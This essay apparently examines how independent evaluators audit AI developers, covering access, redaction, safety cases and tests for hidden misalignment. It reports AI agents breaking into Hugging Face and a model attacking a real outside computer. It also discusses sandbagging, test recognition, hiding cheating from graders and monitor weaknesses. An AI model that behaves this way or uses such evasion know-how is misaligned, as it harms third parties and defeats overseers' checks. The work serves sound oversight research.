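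METR's published work is some evidence that auditors are not simply captured by the developers they check. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic went on working with METR, and in October METR and Redwood Research reported similar weaknesses at OpenAI. Still, these findings are not a severe test of METR's independence, because a developer can repair a weakness in its monitoring and benefit from learning of it. A report that a model is too dangerous to release would harm the developer much more.

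### What a sense of mission can replace

Defenders of non-profit evaluators can reply that Tirole's supervisor cares only about income, while many people in this field took lower pay because they care about the result. Economists call them mission-driven or motivated agents. Vafai (2017) brings human morals into the same three-party model. The basic effect is easy to see if m is what it is worth to the evaluator that the truth comes out:

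gain from reporting + m > k × value of concealment

In the earlier example, the right-hand side was 50. An evaluator with an m of 30 needs a reward of just over 20 for reporting, and one whose m exceeds 50 needs no reward. A regulator that hires such people can pay them a flat salary and avoid the distortions that bounties cause.

The reply is good but incomplete. It fits the reputable Gujarat auditors who cut back their audit work, but m measures commitment to the truth coming out, and an evaluator's mission may be something else. An evaluator who thinks delaying dangerous models matters more than any single report could gain from exaggerating the danger. Another might keep quiet about a fault at a company it trusts because it wants that company to win the race. In either case, a stronger sense of mission makes the report less reliable.

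The motives of people in mission-driven agencies are also uncertain. Kwak cites the view that people who seek jobs at the US Environmental Protection Agency probably have strong opinions about the environment, which may explain why industry has found the agency hard to capture. Some critics say that environmental groups captured it instead. The legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz reject that charge and think agency staff care more about their careers, the quality of their work and professional ethics. If they are right, an AI oversight body should look for people who take pride in accurate work, whatever their views on AI.

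An organisation's commitment also depends on the people who work there, so the organisation can lose it as it grows. The first ten employees of a small charity may all have an m above 50. If the charity then hires a hundred more people to meet demand, many of them will probably be professionals who respond to ordinary incentives.

### Telling bias from an honest difference

Two cases from American banking in Kwak's chapter show how much depends on detail. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the bank's regulator proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to them. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The timing looks bad, but the regulator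 could argue that a single set of rules makes credit cheaper.

The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection, which made IndyMac look sounder than it was and spared it extra restrictions. This decision is much harder to defend as an honest view of the public interest, because the agency was failing to enforce its own rules.

The same distinction helps with AI. An evaluator that sets a high threshold for danger, explains why and applies it to every developer may be wrong, but others can dispute its reasoning. It owes a much fuller explanation if it raises the threshold after seeing a particular company's results. Another useful check is to compare how an overseer treats parties in which it has different interests. If CAISI accepted an excuse from an American developer that it had rejected from a Chinese one, and could point to no technical difference,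 the unequal treatment would probably reflect its mandate rather than its judgement.

Another check is to repeat an evaluator's work and see whom its errors favour. An honest evaluator should err in both directions. Suppose independent checks find ten errors in an evaluator's reports, and all ten favour the developer. If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, this would happen about once in a thousand cases (0.5¹⁰). At least eight of the ten would favour the developer about 5% of the time, so that result would be suspicious but far from conclusive. With only a few developers and a few major models a year, collecting even ten errors could take a long time.

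Errors that point the same way can also come from an honest mistake. If an evaluator's tests never draw out a model's full capabilities, every report will understate the danger, however much the evaluator wants to find it. Such an evaluator has every reason to change the tests once somebody shows it the problem, so one that keeps them and goes on making errors that favour the companies it depends on is harder to believe.

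## Access to a company and control over what is published

Outsiders can judge the direction of an evaluator's errors only if they know what it saw and what it left out of its report. The developer usually influences both. Access covers the models and records that the developer lets the evaluator examine, the staff it can question and the time it has. Editorial control is the right to decide what the published report says. For a check to be credible, the evaluator needs both, because without access it has little to report, and if it cannot publish, only the company learns what it found.

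A developer can give an evaluator access while keeping control over what is published, and an evaluator can control what it publishes without having access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved neither company. Neither developer could edit the result, but METR had no inside information about how they trained the models.

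METR and Redwood Research had almost the reverse arrangement at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

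Evaluators can have good reasons to accept such a trade. They get to study a system they could not otherwise see, and the company can fix the problems they find. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. The monitoring may well have improved, but the public learned little about how well it worked.

### An edit to a review in 2025

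In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download. A malicious user could train such a model further, so OpenAI first did this training itself to see how dangerous the model could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods, but OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would improve its tests for catastrophic risks. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

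METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, while METR counted eight. In one of the urgent recommendations, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

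Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. METR reported that its conclusions did not change, but that it made one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the company's published paper and an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. Readers therefore lost evidence about OpenAI's response to the request for criteria, the one urgent request that METR thought the company had only partly met. The comparison may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell, and they know it existed only because METR was able to mention it.

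In early 2026 METR obtained better terms for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts. This is a narrow sense of editorial control, because a company can still affect how far readers believe a conclusion by removing the evidence for it. To limit the problem, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

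Some later reviews still gave the company a veto. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but a blocked review might leave no public trace, so a series of published reviews without redactions is weak evidence that a company never uses its veto.

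### The conditions that evaluators set

In September 2026 researchers proposed terms for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is the open letter whose limits on commercial ties Accenture does not appear to meet. By mid-October more than 200 people had signed it. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, disclose conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control.
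- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with each other and with company staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators should have funding that would continue after such a dispute.
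- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories accepted that a company could remove material within a limited time to protect customers' information, privacy, security, public safety or "critical interests in intellectual property". The intellectual property exception is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. The letter does not settle who decides when a company calls a training method a critical secret and the evaluator calls it the main evidence of a danger.

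Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which want better terms for their own evaluations, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious self-interested reasons for signing.

### The September pledges and the negotiations

The letter followed a promise by the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outsiders' access. Mother Jones describes this as a commitment to "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

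In private, the companies asked for more control than this suggested, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would carry information to rivals. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, at least with some evaluators.

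Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while it established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Yet METR and Redwood had been unable to disclose this independently after they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer.

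An evaluator may also soften a report without any order from the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate. The investigators planned two days on site but needed six, partly because they had to point out gaps in the records they received. They reported that OpenAI redacted non-public information and that they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. A ban on company vetoes would not remove that pressure while access remains voluntary.

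### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact some of their material, but they may challenge the redactions publicly. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much greater access.

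Under this system, editorial control increases with access, so evaluators do not have to give up one to get more of the other. But Anthropic decides which evaluators move to a higher tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, even if no money depends on it.

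On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to look for covert misbehaviour. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Transluce, a research nonprofit, is to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of neural networks, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

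The table's information on Anthropic's terms comes from CNA and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its information on OpenAI's terms comes from Mother Jones and the newsletter thezvi. References to OpenAI's general practice mean the practice the company described to Reuters in October.

| Evaluator | Duration | Systems and records | Contact with staff | What the company may redact | Right to disclose redactions |
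|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Under way by mid-October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture | Yes, and METR may dispute them publicly |
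| Apollo at OpenAI (six people) | Four months | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data, and records of monitoring and interventions | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run | Saved copies of the model, its outputs and monitoring records from that run | Researchers and engineers responsible for the work | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general practice | Major redactions, under the same practice |
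| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Major redactions, under OpenAI's general practice |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A continuing collaboration | Internal activity of models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general practice | Major redactions, under the same practice |

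Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's do. An ordinary employee doesn't leave after six weeks or need permission to talk to each colleague. thezvi adds that the assessors at OpenAI have no access to Slack, the messaging service where much of the company's discussion happens, and that nobody in the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI must also approve the members of some teams. Mother Jones's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason for caution, but many of the terms the magazine criticises appear in announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

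OpenAI described these agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded work to follow. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it linked them to the White House accord that the companies signed in September. In thezvi's view, the failure to mention Altman's pledge suggests that OpenAI is retreating from it, but a cautious company might also start this way. METR had asked for a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. OpenAI also said it had a preliminary agreement with METR for another, broader test of its monitoring, if the two could settle the scope.

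OpenAI has given up some editorial control since the gpt-oss review. It cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo needs special permission to use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified claims, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish a true account that has no written record.

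Evaluators may not be able to use all the access they are given, however good it is on paper. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces and to leave some of it unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none. His objection is much stronger against a general claim that Anthropic is safe than against an answer to one narrow question.

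### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

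OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement that an internal investigation had confirmed the breach. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it did not say publicly what the three had shared or done.

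The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that the dismissals would discourage other staff from raising concerns or working with outsiders.

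Both sides link the dismissals to outside safety groups. They disagree about whether the researchers mishandled anything confidential and about why OpenAI dismissed them, and the public evidence cannot settle either point. OpenAI's account is hard to test because the company has not disclosed the details, although thezvi, a critic of the company, accepts that it may have legal or ethical reasons for saying little.

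The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, whichever side is right. An engineer who does not know what a colleague did wrong may say less to the next evaluator. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning embedded evaluation. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview. Employees therefore have a clearer idea of who may speak to Apollo, but the company can also keep its most critical staff away from the evaluator.

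### Three reasons for secrecy

Developers give three main reasons for controlling what evaluators publish. A report might help criminals, it might reveal trade secrets, and the evaluators might leak information to rivals. These reasons justify different restrictions.

The fear of leaks has some basis. An evaluator that held secrets from several developers would be an attractive target, and METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

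A developer can reduce the risk of leaks without editing what evaluators publish. The METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring used company devices that never left the building, and METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's hardware. Such measures protect the records while leaving the evaluator free to reach and publish its own conclusions. Having an employee watch the evaluators would also make leaks harder, but staff would probably speak less openly with a colleague listening. A rule against working at two companies at once would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make each one more dependent on a single developer.

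Evaluators may need to withhold instructions to prevent misuse, but they seldom need to withhold their conclusions. They can report that a model gives dangerous help with biology without publishing the questions and answers. Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence, because the same fact can matter to a competitor and to anyone judging the risk. A description of how a developer trains its models to behave well might help a competitor, but it might also show that the training has taught the models to hide bad behaviour.

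Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of this evidence as possible. She works at METR and was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is so undeveloped that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. She therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish the evidence, so that scientists can form their own views. Publication would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors.

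Developers worry that details that let a rival copy a safety method may also help it build a more capable model. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. Redactions can still mislead readers, even when each one has a plausible reason.

An evaluator might make 100 findings, 30 of them unfavourable. The developer might then remove 40% of the favourable findings because they touch on trade secrets, and 80% of the unfavourable ones, perhaps because it looks harder for secrets in passages it dislikes. Readers would see 42 favourable findings and 6 unfavourable ones, so the unfavourable share would fall from 30% to 12.5%. If the developer removed 40% of each kind, the unfavourable share would stay at 30%.

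The figures are invented, but they show why an evaluator needs the right to describe redactions. An evaluator with that right could warn readers that the missing evidence was worse than what remained, without revealing any of it. Otherwise, readers would have no reason to suspect that the 48 findings they saw were unrepresentative.

### METR's report on Anthropic's pace of development

METR used this right in November 2026, when it published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speed of this research matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to deal with new risks. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

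METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It thought AI had caused most of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck would slow progress within the next 12 months.

Some of the supporting evidence became public. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR collected these figures from interviews and informal polls, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

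METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore largely has to trust METR on one of the report's most important conclusions.

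Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because both are reasons to remove the same passages.

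METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote internally. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

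Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that indicator, but it conveyed more certainty than the company had. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

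So Anthropic's control over the evidence did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. This is an improvement on a review that needs the company's approval, but a weaker result for anyone who doubts METR's judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outside scientists most need to see evidence when it is this ambiguous, since another competent team might read it differently. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

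The finding may not have damaged Anthropic much, either. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome news that it was developing its models twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment, or that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell, would be a harder test of whether the company allows damaging findings to be published.

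McCandlish said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluation announced in October, under which Anthropic may redact only narrowly defined categories of information. An account of what is speeding up research might not fit any of those categories. If Anthropic keeps to them, METR's embedded team should be able to publish more of its evidence. If Anthropic interprets them to include anything useful to a rival, METR will be able to publish its conclusions but not the reasons for them. Delaying publication might sometimes be a better compromise than permanent redaction, since many technical secrets lose their value once competitors have found the same methods.

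## From an alignment claim to an audit opinion

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish still has to turn what it has seen into a judgement that a regulator, an insurer or a customer can act on. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not sabotage the company's safety research. It takes five steps to get from that claim to an opinion:

1. The developer states the claim precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false.
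2. The auditor gathers evidence, such as training records, test results and interviews.
3. The auditor decides whether the evidence is sufficient, by asking whether it would probably have looked different if the claim were false.
4. The auditor gives an opinion, says how confident it is and lists what it could not check.
5. The opinion expires on a set date, or earlier if something it depends on changes.

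The third step is the hardest in AI. An accountant can check a company's claim to have $10 million in the bank by asking the bank, but an auditor looking for hidden goals in a model has no comparable source to ask.

The fifth step matters more for AI than for most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. In November 2026 METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had finished training two more internal models by then, according to The Indian Express, and METR's agreement did not cover them. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic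 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. At this pace, each report may be out of date before the next one appears.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics can challenge a particular step because a safety case, unlike a list of test scores, shows how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in this way about misalignment. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the last claim with four arguments, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the particular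 training these models received, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic judges the danger "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument, and concludes that it is "very unlikely".

Whether that step is justified depends on how independent the four arguments are. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all four would be wrong 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests on those models would have found a problem. If several of the arguments rely on the same kind of test, and models can recognize it as a test, the chance that they are all wrong is much closer to 20%. An auditor should therefore check whether the arguments share weaknesses before relying on how many there are.

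A developer that writes its own safety case also decides which dangers to consider and how to frame them. METR distinguishes reviewing such a case from building an independent one. It attempted to build an independent case in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, but most of its published work on Anthropic's risk reports has been review.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit warrants.

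| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
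| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same with more confidence, but still without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose a company that was lying | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At present, every audit opinion on an advanced AI developer depends on the developer having told the auditor the truth. Such an opinion can still be useful, because much of what goes wrong in a company is due to mistakes rather than lies, and an outsider can notice dangers that an honest developer overlooks. But a regulator should not treat an AAL-1 opinion as protection against a developer that has decided to cheat.

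### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, which began with the agreements of November 2026, is organised around claims. Subversion here means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess whether:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
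3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on the training claim and another on the other three, and each will list the questions it could not assess.

The fourth claim supports the second and third. If a model can plan without leaving a readable trace, clean test results or a year of uneventful use are weaker evidence that it is not planning anything. An auditor that found serious problems with the fourth claim would have to lower its confidence in the second and third, even if nothing else changed.

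Apollo also has few established methods to follow. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which are the claims Apollo is examining.

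### "Training did not incentivise subversion"

The first claim, about what the training rewarded, is almost certainly false if taken literally. A large training run scores a huge number of attempts, and models often find ways to cheat the scoring, some of which involve hiding something from the grader. The claim becomes worth auditing once OpenAI and Apollo agree on which behaviours count and how much rewarded concealment would be enough to matter. Switching off a monitor to avoid getting caught, for example, is much closer to subversion than cheating by writing code that recognises a test.

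With the training records and saved copies of models that OpenAI is giving Apollo, an auditor could:

- read a random sample of high-scoring attempts and count those that succeeded by deceiving the grader or evading a control;
- run the same tests on copies saved before and after each stage of training, since a rise in covert behaviour would point to the stage responsible;
- examine what happened after engineers penalised a particular cheat, because the model may have stopped cheating or may have learned to cheat less visibly;
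- establish what each grader could see, because a grader that reads a model's reasoning and marks down suspicious thoughts rewards the model for not writing them down.

A random sample can miss rare subversion. If an auditor reads 3,000 high-scoring attempts and finds no subversion, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. In a run with 10 million such attempts, there could still be about 10,000 rewarded acts of subversion, or 20,000 if the auditor would recognise only half of the cases it read. Targeted searches can do better than random ones, but only for the kinds of subversion that somebody thought to search for.

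An auditor would refute the claim by finding both that training regularly rewarded attempts that evaded a control and that later copies of the model evaded controls more often, including on tasks unlike those in training. Either finding alone would be harder to interpret. If training rewarded evasions but the model's behaviour did not change, the pressure might have been too weak to matter. If the behaviour changed but the auditor found no rewarded evasions, the change might have another cause, or the auditor may have missed the relevant attempts.

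Even a well-supported claim would leave much unknown, because OpenAI selects the models and data that Apollo sees. The claim could also be true of a dangerous model, since training that rewards only good behaviour can still produce a bad goal, as it did in CoinRun, where agents ignored the coin. The first claim therefore covers one possible cause of subversion, and Apollo needs the other three claims to say anything about whether subversion occurs.

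A developer may not know the answer to an auditor's question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire about the training of Claude Opus 4. One item concerned whether training had penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company. An auditor that had accepted that answer would have given a wrong opinion even though nobody had lied to it.

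### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It weakens the third of the five steps, because a dangerous model that recognises a test may produce the same result as a safe one.

OpenAI's playbook reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the model is not inclined to sandbag or recognised a test for sandbagging and passed it.

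Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if a subversive model can recognise the test. Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance that a model is subversive at 10%. Harmless models always pass the test. A subversive model always passes if it recognises the test, and otherwise fails 80% of the time. If a subversive model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If it recognises the test half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10%.

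The 52% may also underestimate awareness, since it includes only suspicions that the model wrote down. METR argued that Opus 4 could have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them.

Models also mistake real systems for parts of a test. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the target of a hacking exercise, tried eight times to leave the task and then attacked a real organisation's computer over an internet connection it was not supposed to have. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, only 1% of the model's reasoning blocks mentioned that the target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers were that the machine had been built for the exercise, and the rest were that it was a real machine but still part of the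 exercise. METR has since agreed to investigate this incident and three others independently.

Records of real use, the subject of Apollo's third claim, are therefore valuable but not decisive. They avoid most of the artificiality of a test, but a model that mistakes real work for a test may behave differently than it otherwise would. Auditors can at least test whether models can tell evaluations from real use. METR has recommended doing so, ideally after training the models to make the distinction well, so that the result is closer to an upper limit on their ability.

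### Tests that find too little

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. A model's performance depends on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry, and on how much text it may process. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in a set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit tested. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound.

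A finding that a model "cannot" do something dangerous means only that it did not do it with the harness and budget used in the test. The auditor has to judge whether an attacker would try harder. A low success rate can also mislead. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which is cheap for a serious criminal.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions well enough to avoid suspicion. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company was not confident in the result because it thought it had drawn out too little of the model's ability, and that it had no alternative test. An auditor in that position should decline to give an opinion on whether the model can do this, even if the developer wants one.

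### Training towards known tests

A developer that knows an auditor's tests can train its model to pass them, even without intending to cheat. Engineers who see a bad result will try to fix the behaviour and rerun the test, and the second result shows mainly that the fix works on that test. Test questions also end up on the internet and then in training data.

METR raised a version of this problem in 2025. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating Anthropic had caught, which could have taught the model either to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic argued that the model was not hiding anything, because mentions of cheating in its reasoning had declined at the same rate as cheating in its code. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to conceal its cheating.

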